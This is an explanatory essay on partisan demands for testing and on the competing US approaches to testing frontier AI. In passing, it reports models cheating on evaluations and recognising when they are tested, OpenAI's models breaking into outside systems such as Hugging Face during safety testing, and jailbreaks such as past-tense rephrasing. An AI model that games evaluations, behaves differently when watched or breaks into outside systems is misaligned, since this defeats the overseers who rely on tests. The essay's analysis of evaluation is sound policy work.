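# Partisan demands for AI testing, and whether testing regimes survive them

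## What a testing regime is and how a demand for testing becomes a political weapon

MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative US advocacy group, asked six AI chatbots on 23 June that year to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Three put Donald Trump last, two put him first and one gave no ranking. About two weeks later Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, cited the exercise in letters demanding internal records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta.

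Bailey's letters are an example of a test demand, a public call for someone or something to be tested, whether or not the caller wants the answer. People make such demands about politicians' minds, voting machines, vaccines and, increasingly, AI models. Some want evidence and others want to damage the target, but the wording of the call seldom shows which. It helps to look at the testing regime behind the call, the standing arrangement that fixes six settings.

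| Setting | What it fixes | The 2025 chatbot ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what sits the test | Six chatbots of the group's choosing |
| Tester | Who runs the test, and who pays them | An advocacy group with a declared side |
| Criterion | What counts as a pass, a failure or neither | No stated standard for a correct ranking |
| Access | How much the tester can see, and for how long | The chatbots' answers to one question |
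| Publication | What outsiders get to read | The question, the date and excerpts from the answers |
| Consequence | What follows from each result | Nothing, until Bailey added a legal threat |

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives a very similar list of what the leading AI developers now control: what to assess, who tests, the payment, the release of results and their interpretation. Whoever controls these settings has a good deal of influence over the result. The result binds both sides if they fix all the settings beforehand. Otherwise, somebody will choose the remaining ones after seeing the result.

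### What people do with an open setting

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had ranked Trump first, and Bailey sent no letter about it. Platformer's column *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* pointed out that month that Grok had recently been calling itself "MechaHitler". That made Grok an easier target for an official worried about antisemitic chatbots. But Bailey's legal argument was that companies deceive Missouri consumers if they advertise neutral facts and deliver a slant. Leaving out a chatbot whose answer he thought correct is at least consistent with that argument.

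The letter to Microsoft is harder to defend. Microsoft's Copilot was the chatbot that gave no ranking, but Bailey (2025) counted it among three that "rated President Donald Trump dead last" and said that one other chatbot had refused to answer. In the accompanying press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, the Missouri Attorney General's Office named only ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini as having ranked Trump last, yet still listed Copilot among the chatbots with "deeply misleading answers". This may have been a slip in a letter adapted for four recipients. Still, companies received letters whether their chatbots ranked Trump last or declined to rank him. A test that counts refusal as failure measures compliance, because a chatbot can pass only by giving the answer that the person demanding the test wants.

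Bailey also left the consequence open. He invoked the state's consumer-protection law, hinted that the companies could lose their federal immunity as neutral publishers, and asked for every document on how they suppress or demote any input. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Platformer that winning in court is often not the main purpose of such letters. The documents may embarrass a company, and an official can then use the embarrassment to press for policy changes, so on her account the company is penalized before anyone has established a violation.

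Someone who demands a test can also change the criterion after another person claims to have met it. At a rally in July 2018, Trump offered $1 million to a charity of Elizabeth Warren's choice if the Democratic senator took a DNA test and it showed she was "an Indian". Warren published a test that October that pointed to a Native American ancestor six to ten generations back, according to Star-Telegram's *‘Who cares?’ Trump denies offer to pay Warren $1 million* (2018). KBZK's *Trump says ‘who cares’ after Warren takes DNA test* (2018) reports that Trump first shrugged at the result and denied making the offer. Fortune (2018) reported that he then said he would pay only if he could "test her personally", and that by the next morning he was calling the test "bogus".

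So within two days he had reopened the questions of what would follow from the test, who would run it and how. The original offer allowed this because nobody had agreed how much ancestry would count or which laboratory would look for it. The Cherokee Nation also dismissed the DNA test as useless, so the objections did not come only from Warren's opponents. Warren had answered a question whose terms her opponent still controlled, and it is unclear that she had passed anything.

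Calls for more testing can work the same way. "Test it first" is often good advice, but it becomes a way to delay when the people asking won't say what result would be enough, because each clean result then leads to another request. Opponents of a product can delay its release by asking for one more safety study, and its makers can delay regulation by asking for one more study of harm.

The opposite move is to attack whoever produced an unwelcome result while leaving the measurement alone. Bailey did this in the same letter, where he called the independence of social media fact-checkers a "fig leaf" and noted that Big Tech had often paid for them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have made a similar case against METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, over its staff's personal and professional ties. Funding and ties are fair to question when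 outsiders have to take a result on trust, but they matter less when outsiders can repeat the test. MRC Free Speech America printed its question, so anyone who distrusted the group could have typed it into the same chatbots that week. The group's politics are relevant to what it concluded from the answers, but hardly to whether the chatbots gave them.

### Partisan capture, and a check for it

Partisan capture occurs when people support or reject a test according to which side its result would help. Regulatory capture, an older worry, occurs when firms bend a rule or a regulator to serve themselves. Kalkar and colleagues warn that testing mandates without sound institutional design invite regulatory capture, and they list ideological capture as a further danger. Partisan and regulatory capture call for different remedies. Keeping the testing institution away from the firms' money does a lot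 to prevent regulatory capture, but half the public can still reject the result of a flawless test run by an independent laboratory, because partisan capture happens among the people who hear the result.

One check works on nearly every case: *would the caller accept the same test, the same tester and the same consequence for their own side?*

Bailey does badly on it. He was a lead plaintiff in *Murthy v. Missouri*, in which Missouri and Louisiana objected to federal officials pressing social networks to remove posts. Platformer's columnist called that pressure near-identical to Bailey's own. Bailey presented the lawsuit and his own demands as one campaign against censorship, but it is hard to imagine him accepting the same demand from a Democratic attorney general who wanted xAI's training records because Grok had ranked Trump first.

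The law offers an example that does pass. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the National Rifle Association, the gun-rights group, against a New York regulator who had pressed insurers to stop serving it. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago Law School told Platformer that the same rule also protects AI companies from a state attorney general who threatens a consumer-protection case to change how a chatbot ranks Trump.

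The check can mislead, because a selective demand may still be supported by evidence. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) reports 208,152 ratings from 7,434 participants, covering 1,600 AI responses to 200 prompts drawn from Reddit users. The default answers of every model except Grok won more approval from liberals than from conservatives. Someone who tests ChatGPT and skips Grok may therefore be a hypocrite and still have evidence for the choice. This finding gives little support to Bailey's particular claim, since approval is not accuracy and one question about antisemitism is thin evidence of a general slant. Sometimes a demand falls on one person simply because only that person made the claim. Warren had described herself as having Native American ancestry, so asking the other ninety-nine senators for DNA tests would have been fair but would have served no purpose.

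The check, then, gives evidence about the caller. Whether the result is right depends on the settings. The neutrality study's criterion, approval from people on both sides, is one that opponents could agree on before seeing any scores. The study also found that approval fell significantly when prompts on the same issues were politically charged rather than neutral, so a tester free to choose the wording can make almost any model look worse.

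### What AI safety evaluations measure

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Tests of *capabilities* measure what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a finding that frontier models surpass PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. Tests of *tendencies*, which specialists call propensities, measure how the model behaves when it has a choice, such as whether it cheats on a task it could do honestly. Tests of *safeguards* check whether the model's protections hold up against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. The Singapore document also cites a competition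 that turned up more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in public use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), simply putting a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get around safety training.

Observers learn more from a failure on such a test than from a pass. A single set of working instructions for an attack proves that the model can produce them, while a pass shows only that the testers' own attempts did not succeed. If a safeguard fails independently on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.3% and *n* at 1,000, that chance is about 5%. So a thousand clean attempts are still compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with three failures per thousand, or 3,000 in a million similar requests. This calculation makes the unrealistic assumption that attackers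 try things at random.

Evaluations can also be unreliable because testers have too little access or time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access lets testers only send prompts and read outputs, grey-box access lets them see some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access lets them see all of those workings and train the model further. Outsiders often get only black-box access. Limited access and short testing windows both raise the risk of a false negative, where testers miss a dangerous capability. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More access would also reduce false positives, where testers overestimate a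 danger, so a model's failure on a test deserves scrutiny too.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to notice when one is under way, so testers have to guess how the same model would act unobserved. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that a test of the finished model could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

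The Singapore document concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each admitted the same about dangerous capabilities in their own models. No developer can now meet a demand to prove its model safe, so people who want to delay a release will always have an honest-sounding reason to ask for more testing. People who want the release to go ahead can cite a clean result and imply that it shows more than it does.

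### Who tests today

Developers run their own tests and largely set the terms for tests by others. The US government's testing office is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In August 2026 the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not release the document, the metrics or a starting date, so outsiders could not tell what would count as a pass (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In Britain, UK AISI tests frontier models. In an early statement about outside evaluation, it judged the science too young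 for a test to certify a system as safe.

Third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which are neither developers nor government bodies, mostly work at the developers' invitation. "You have to stay on their good side", Chan told Axios of the companies, and he blamed that dependence for evaluators' short testing windows and limited access. The terms improved somewhat on 16 November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argued that the arrangement still falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had pledged in September. American law is only starting to require outside evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Illinois statute that requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, and a Californian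 one that sets up official recognition for testers but does not require any developer to use them.

### Campbell's law

As more decisions come to depend on these evaluations, more people will have a reason to manipulate them. In the 1970s Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure they put on it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to track. This became known as Campbell's law. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one case, contractors in Texarkana who taught struggling pupils for fees that depended on gains in test scores were found to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, raised the same suspicion about AI benchmarks, telling Axios that if every model scores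 95%, the companies may be training on the test.

In another of Campbell's examples, people in Chicago trusted the census and suspected the vote, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote and very few protected the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census, so nobody had much reason to tamper with it. If he was right, adding precautions to a test will not make people trust it as long as the stakes rise faster than the precautions.

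Campbell also urged evaluators to test only policies and programmes and refuse to test people, partly because people whose careers are at stake can sabotage an evaluation and will try to. AI developers can do the same as long as outside testing is voluntary. Campbell had no complete remedy, but he wanted researchers to study who catches the cheating. An outside evaluator caught it in Texarkana, and the teachers' union, which was not neutral, caught it in a later project of the same kind in Seattle.

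## Three views of who should test advanced AI

AI developers who test their own models have much the same incentive as the contractors in Texarkana. Americans disagree about who should test the models instead, or whether anyone else should. Some want independent experts backed by law. Others see the demand for tests as one faction's bid for power and would let the companies police themselves. Meanwhile, the federal government has started building a system in which security agencies test models confidentially.

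Some people fit more than one of these camps. The chief executive of Anthropic has called for mandatory outside testing and has also signed a White House pledge of self-policing, and his company was one of three that reviewed a draft of the government's confidential scheme.

### Independent experts with legal backing

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), that chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. If the tests indicated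 an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

Amodei had not always wanted this. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary rules. When a company commits to a fixed list of safety requirements, items that matter very little can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are left off the list. So Anthropic backed only laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei thinks the case for waiting ended with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he says "scrambled the global cybersecurity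 landscape".

Amodei's earlier caution is still a good argument against his new proposal. Developers admit that current tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability, so no model can pass the way an aircraft wing passes a load test. A government official would have to decide how much remaining doubt is "unacceptable", and one who disliked a company could use that judgement against it. Amodei recognizes this danger. He would limit the blocking power to the four listed risks, and he wants "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", though he does not specify them in the essay.

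In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) address the remaining doubt more directly by proposing that auditors grade how much confidence a finding deserves, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor's conclusion rests on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely the company's own information, mostly about particular systems | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
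| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of risks across the whole company | Recommended near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, and a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

On this scale, even the best audit possible today cannot rule out that the company has deceived the auditor about something important. Stating this limit is useful in a partisan dispute because it shows that a politician who cites an AAL-1 audit as proof that a model is safe is claiming something the auditor declined to claim.

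The case for using auditors, rather than just making companies publish more, is that many details about a model's safety are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. An auditor can read the private records and publish a conclusion, as accountants do with company finances. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise and agility. They would have auditors disclose their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period before moving to or from a developer. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would also attach conditions to each finding, which would lapse when those conditions no longer held, since a developer can change a model within days of the audit.

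Private auditors have their own interests, so somebody has to check them too. *Frontier AI Auditing* models this oversight on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to police the firms that audit listed companies. People from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI helped to write the paper, and a law requiring audits would bring such organisations work. Critics already question METR's funding and staff ties.

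American legislators have begun to write such testers into law as "independent verification organizations", which are licensed, expert-led bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues list the efforts so far. Connecticut passed a pilot scheme in May 2026 that lets the state select up to five of these bodies, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for them. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would go much further by having organisations licensed through the Commerce Department assess large frontier developers every six months.

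The developers disagree about what the law should be. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, OpenAI wants a single federal standard to replace state laws, while Anthropic opposes scrapping the state laws unless Congress passes something equally strong. Google wants audits to remain voluntary and an industry-backed body under federal supervision to verify them.

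Supporters of independent testing also disagree about what AI should be tested for. Amodei's list is short and concerns public safety. Brundage and colleagues add what they call emergent social phenomena, such as addiction to AI. Kalkar and colleagues complain that the bills concentrate on catastrophic risks from a few companies' models and neglect everyday harms. In their example, an employer can use the same model to draft emails, which may not need an outside check, or to screen job applicants, which may. They would therefore tie each finding to a particular version of a system in a particular use.

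A longer list is fairer to the people AI affects, but it also takes testers further into matters Americans already fight about. Kalkar and colleagues sensibly propose that lawmakers, not testers, decide which risks need regulating. A tester who decides both what counts as harm and whether a model causes it will be accused of picking harms to suit one side. Lawmakers are partisan too, so the fight over what counts as harm would move to the legislature, but it would at least happen before anyone had seen a score.

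### Companies that police themselves

David Sacks thinks the people demanding tests are the problem. In October 2025, Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. That month, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" (Fortune, 2025).

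By November Sacks was calling the people he had in mind a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" and claiming that they were turning the public against AI, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. In September 2026, as an outside adviser, he was still using the phrase for a network that he says wants tougher rules at the expense of American competitiveness. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, explains that Sacks means groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how money and time can do the most good. Trump went further that week. He told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the whole thing is a hoax", referring to the idea that AI might take over.

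Sacks is right that the network exists. Groups linked to effective altruism have paid for AI safety work for years, and one of them, now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Scribner adds that *Time* found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, although neither Amodei nor Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. These ties are a reason to ask who would gain from a testing law, though they aren't evidence of whether a given model can help to build a weapon. Economists have a theory about who gains from such laws.

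In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation, and that the state designs and runs it largely for their benefit. Established firms gain a good deal when a rule makes it harder for new rivals to enter the market. Because only a few firms share the gain, each has a strong reason to lobby. The cost is spread across so many customers that each loses too little to make a fight worthwhile.

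Bruce Yandle, another American economist, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists wanted these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted them because they shut down legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave politicians an argument they could repeat in public, and the bootleggers profited without needing to conspire with the Baptists.

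Sacks casts the safety movement as the Baptists and Anthropic as the bootlegger. The mechanism is plausible, because much of the cost of an audit does not depend on the size of the company. If an audit costs $10 million, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a developer with $50 million would spend 20%. Amodei's threshold partly answers this worry, because only models trained with a great deal of computing power would need tests, and few start-ups train those. But the rule would still apply to a start-up that was about to catch up with Anthropic, which is the kind of rival an established company has most reason to fear.

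Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives three reasons to reject the charge. First, experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent at 10% or more. Second, the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Third, Alexander thinks such warnings would be an incredibly dumb corporate plot. One could add that Amodei is asking for tests that would apply to Anthropic's own models.

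This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, and it refutes the cruder versions of what Sacks and others allege. It is weaker evidence against Yandle's argument, because his Baptists were sincere too. A company can believe its own warnings and still end up with a law that protects it from competition. Finding out whether that has happened requires looking at the rule itself and at which companies it would keep out. Sacks jibed that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

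In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (September 2026), Sacks also put the responsibility for safety on developers and described public fear of AI as "becoming a panic". He argued that developers who think the industry is moving too fast can slow down without asking Washington. Bolt (2026) enthusiastically took up this argument in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. The administration also argues that the worldview behind the safety movement would put the United States at risk of falling behind China.

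Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), relies on long-standing laws to deal with criminals. It tells the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It is harder to decide whom to charge when a model breaks into another company's systems on its own during a test, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

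Self-policing became official on 29 September 2026. Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI) signed a short White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". "They understand that they have to self-police", he told reporters, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that each company should set up:

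1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives all the reports and makes sure that someone acts on them.

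The self-policing camp also wants an outside auditor, so its dispute with Amodei is narrower than the talk of doomers and hoaxes suggests. They disagree about what should happen when the auditor finds something alarming. Amodei's proposal would let the government stop the release, while the accord has the auditor report to the company's own board and gives no outsider the power to stop anything. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards for AI safety. Stigler's theory applies to this arrangement at least as well as to Amodei's, since six of the largest AI companies will be writing rules that their smaller rivals may one day have to follow.

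Events around the signing support both sides. The day before it, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which is what Sacks says a responsible company can do by itself. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also cites a New York Times report, published that Tuesday, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. When slowing down is voluntary, a company can choose not to, and outsiders may learn of that choice only from the press.

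Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was wary of putting "so much faith in self-policing". The signatories and their allies also disagreed about what they had achieved. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Its text is compatible with both views, since it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

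### Security agencies that test in confidence

For one danger, hacking, the Trump administration had already decided that self-policing was not enough. The worry, as the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) explained, is that advanced models can find unknown software flaws by themselves, write the code to exploit them and run complicated attacks while people do very little. Trump's June order, Executive Order 14409, therefore brought in the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps to protect the government's own. The order sets up the following process:

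1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA (for the Department of War) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, for Homeland Security) develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others.
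3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out reading it as authority for a mandatory licence. The 30 days run before the release to trusted partners, although many summaries say they run before the public release. That is several times longer than Apollo Research and UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 30-day period was the product of bargaining with the industry. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to the lobbying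 firm BGR (2026). PPC Land (2026) cites a consultant's account that Trump postponed signing the stricter draft after objections from the industry and Sacks.

The order contains no reason for classifying the benchmark, but there are plausible ones. If officials announced that a certain model could break into a certain kind of power-station software, attackers would learn which model to get and what to use it on. Secrecy also keeps developers from training on the questions. The NSA presumably knows of software flaws that it would never show to a private auditor. Even Brundage and colleagues accept that some safety information should stay confidential.

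These reasons support temporary secrecy better than permanent secrecy. Security researchers commonly wait to publish a flaw until the maker has fixed it. The order creates a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies can find flaws and distribute patches, so officials will often know when a result is no longer dangerous. But the order sets no date or condition for releasing results. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the agencies decide what is appropriate.

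The order is also much narrower than Amodei's proposal. Its benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was not unusually good at hacking would not become a covered model.

The White House finished a voluntary framework in August 2026 whose benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials kept the framework private even though it is not itself classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and on 4 August officials took representatives of more than ten companies through the document at the White House. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or who had access to it.

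None of the arguments for classifying a benchmark justifies keeping the rules of the process private. Nolan (2026) reported that smaller AI companies objected almost at once. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition of groups from the left and the right that wants the framework published, and points out that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A company that has read the rules can prepare for them, while its competitors have to guess. If regulatory capture means rules that favour large established firms, the private framework is a better example than anything in Amodei's essay. It came from an administration whose advisers had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture.

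The framework does favour smaller developers in one way. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it exempts open models, which anyone can download and modify. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued that early restrictions on open models would hand the market to a few closed competitors. The exemption is odd as a security measure, because nobody can recall an open model once attackers have a copy, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards after a bad result.

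Some observers also question how voluntary the arrangement is. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it "voluntary in form", and Conner calls it a de facto licensing system. At the end of June, according to 高, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved the customers one by one. Earlier that month, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic take two models offline. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in its model. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it was using. The order does not specify what follows from a bad result, so officials have been deciding case by case.

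The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Without outside validation, nobody with the right expertise can catch the director's mistakes. The order's wording is less clear. Three agencies build the benchmark together, and the director must consult other officials. But the sentence that gives the director the final "determination" directly follows a clause about determining the threshold, so it could mean that the director sets the threshold, decides which models cross it, or does both.

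The objection holds on any of these readings, because everyone who might correct the director works for the same president. Colleagues would probably tell an official who misjudged a model, but they might not speak up if the official went easy on a company the president liked or was hard on one he didn't. The public would have no benchmark, threshold or result to check the decision against.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes to keep the benchmark classified and put an assessor between the developers and the agencies that make the decisions. Federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory already have secure buildings and cleared staff. They also take no money from the AI companies, because their operating agreements restrict outside work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners, who can now get early access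 to the most powerful models without meeting any stated standard. The proposal would add some delay, but it would do much to prevent errors and regulatory capture. It would do less to prevent political pressure, since the research centres depend on the Defense Department for their contracts and the agencies would still make the final decision.

### Where the three views part

Each camp relies on assumptions about how people behave once a test has political consequences. Most of these assumptions are empirical, and older disputes offer evidence about several of them.

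1. *Can a test without agreed rules settle a dispute?* Amodei's "unacceptable" risk and the NSA's secret threshold both leave the public without a stated pass mark. So do the cognitive tests that Americans demand of their presidents.
2. *Does a clean result persuade the people who demanded the test?* If it does not, better evaluations will do little to calm the argument over AI, whoever runs them. Election officials have faced this problem with voting machines and ballot audits.
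3. *Do legal standards hold against political pressure?* Amodei's plan needs a regulator that can block a popular product or clear an unpopular one. Drug and vaccine approval is the closest precedent.
4. *Can a government laboratory report unwelcome results?* Confidential testing is worth little if the testers tell their superiors what they want to hear. A laboratory that tested a battery additive in 1953 came under this kind of pressure, and CAISI has recently stopped publishing its reports.
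5. *Are private evaluators independent enough?* The auditing proposals depend on it, and so does the White House accord. The dispute over METR is about little else.
6. *Can a test supplied by a rival be trusted?* Elon Musk has suggested that competitors review one another's models. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a motive to exaggerate them, a combination that matters for the shutdown of the two Anthropic models in June 2026.
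7. *How far have Americans already divided by party over AI testing?* If most of them have not yet taken sides, the camps still have time to agree on a criterion before they know whom it will hurt.

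## Can a test without agreed rules settle a dispute? Cognitive tests for presidents

After the Republican convention nominated Senator Barry Goldwater for president in July 1964, two editors at *Fact*, a New York magazine, decided to warn the country about him. They wrote to 12,356 psychiatrists to ask whether he was psychologically fit for the office. *Goldwater v. Ginzburg* (Waterman, 1969), the appeal court's opinion in the libel case that followed, reports that 2,417 replied. Of those, 1,189 answered no, 657 answered yes and 571 said they did not know enough about him. *Time* reported that *Fact* put the figure of 1,189 on its cover. That was 49% of those who replied, but less than 10% of those asked.

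The editors had settled on their answer before they wrote to the psychiatrists. On the day Goldwater was nominated, Warren Boroson, the managing editor, told a union leader that his article would trace Goldwater's temper to "deep-seated doubts about his masculinity". In their letter to the psychiatrists, the editors stated as fact that Goldwater had had two nervous breakdowns, which his doctor denied. They also cited a survey in which psychiatrists preferred the Democratic president, Lyndon Johnson, to Goldwater by ten to one, but left out that Johnson had an even bigger lead over the other leading Republicans. This suggests that many psychiatrists objected to the party more than to Goldwater's mind.

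Nobody defined "fit", and 1,749 of the replies were unsigned. Ralph Ginzburg, the publisher, edited the replies he printed, removing remarks that favoured Goldwater and adding sentences of his own.

Goldwater lost the election and sued. As a public figure he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that Ginzburg knew his claims were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. The jury awarded Goldwater $1 in compensation and $75,000 in punitive damages. The appeal court upheld the verdict in 1969, though Judge Waterman wrote that voters need to know about the mental stability of anyone who might control nuclear weapons.

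### The Goldwater rule

The American Psychiatric Association (APA) had protested before the issue came out, and its president called the replies "a hodge-podge of the personal political opinions of selected psychiatrists". In 1973 the association adopted what became known as the Goldwater rule (Levin, 2016, *Goldwater Rule's Origins Based on Long-Ago Controversy*). It bars psychiatrists from offering a professional opinion about a public figure unless they have examined that person and obtained authorisation to speak. The first version covered only diagnoses, and the APA later widened it to any professional opinion (Martin-Joy, 2015, *Goldwater v. Ginzburg*).

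The poll is a good argument for the rule. Levin thinks many of the psychiatrists who called Goldwater unfit were expressing political bias in psychiatric terms. Another psychiatrist, Joseph Schachter, found Goldwater "somewhat frightening" as a politician but could not honestly call him psychologically unfit. Careless diagnoses also hurt the person diagnosed. Goldwater testified that when strangers smiled at him in the street, he no longer knew whether they were being friendly or thinking about his masculinity.

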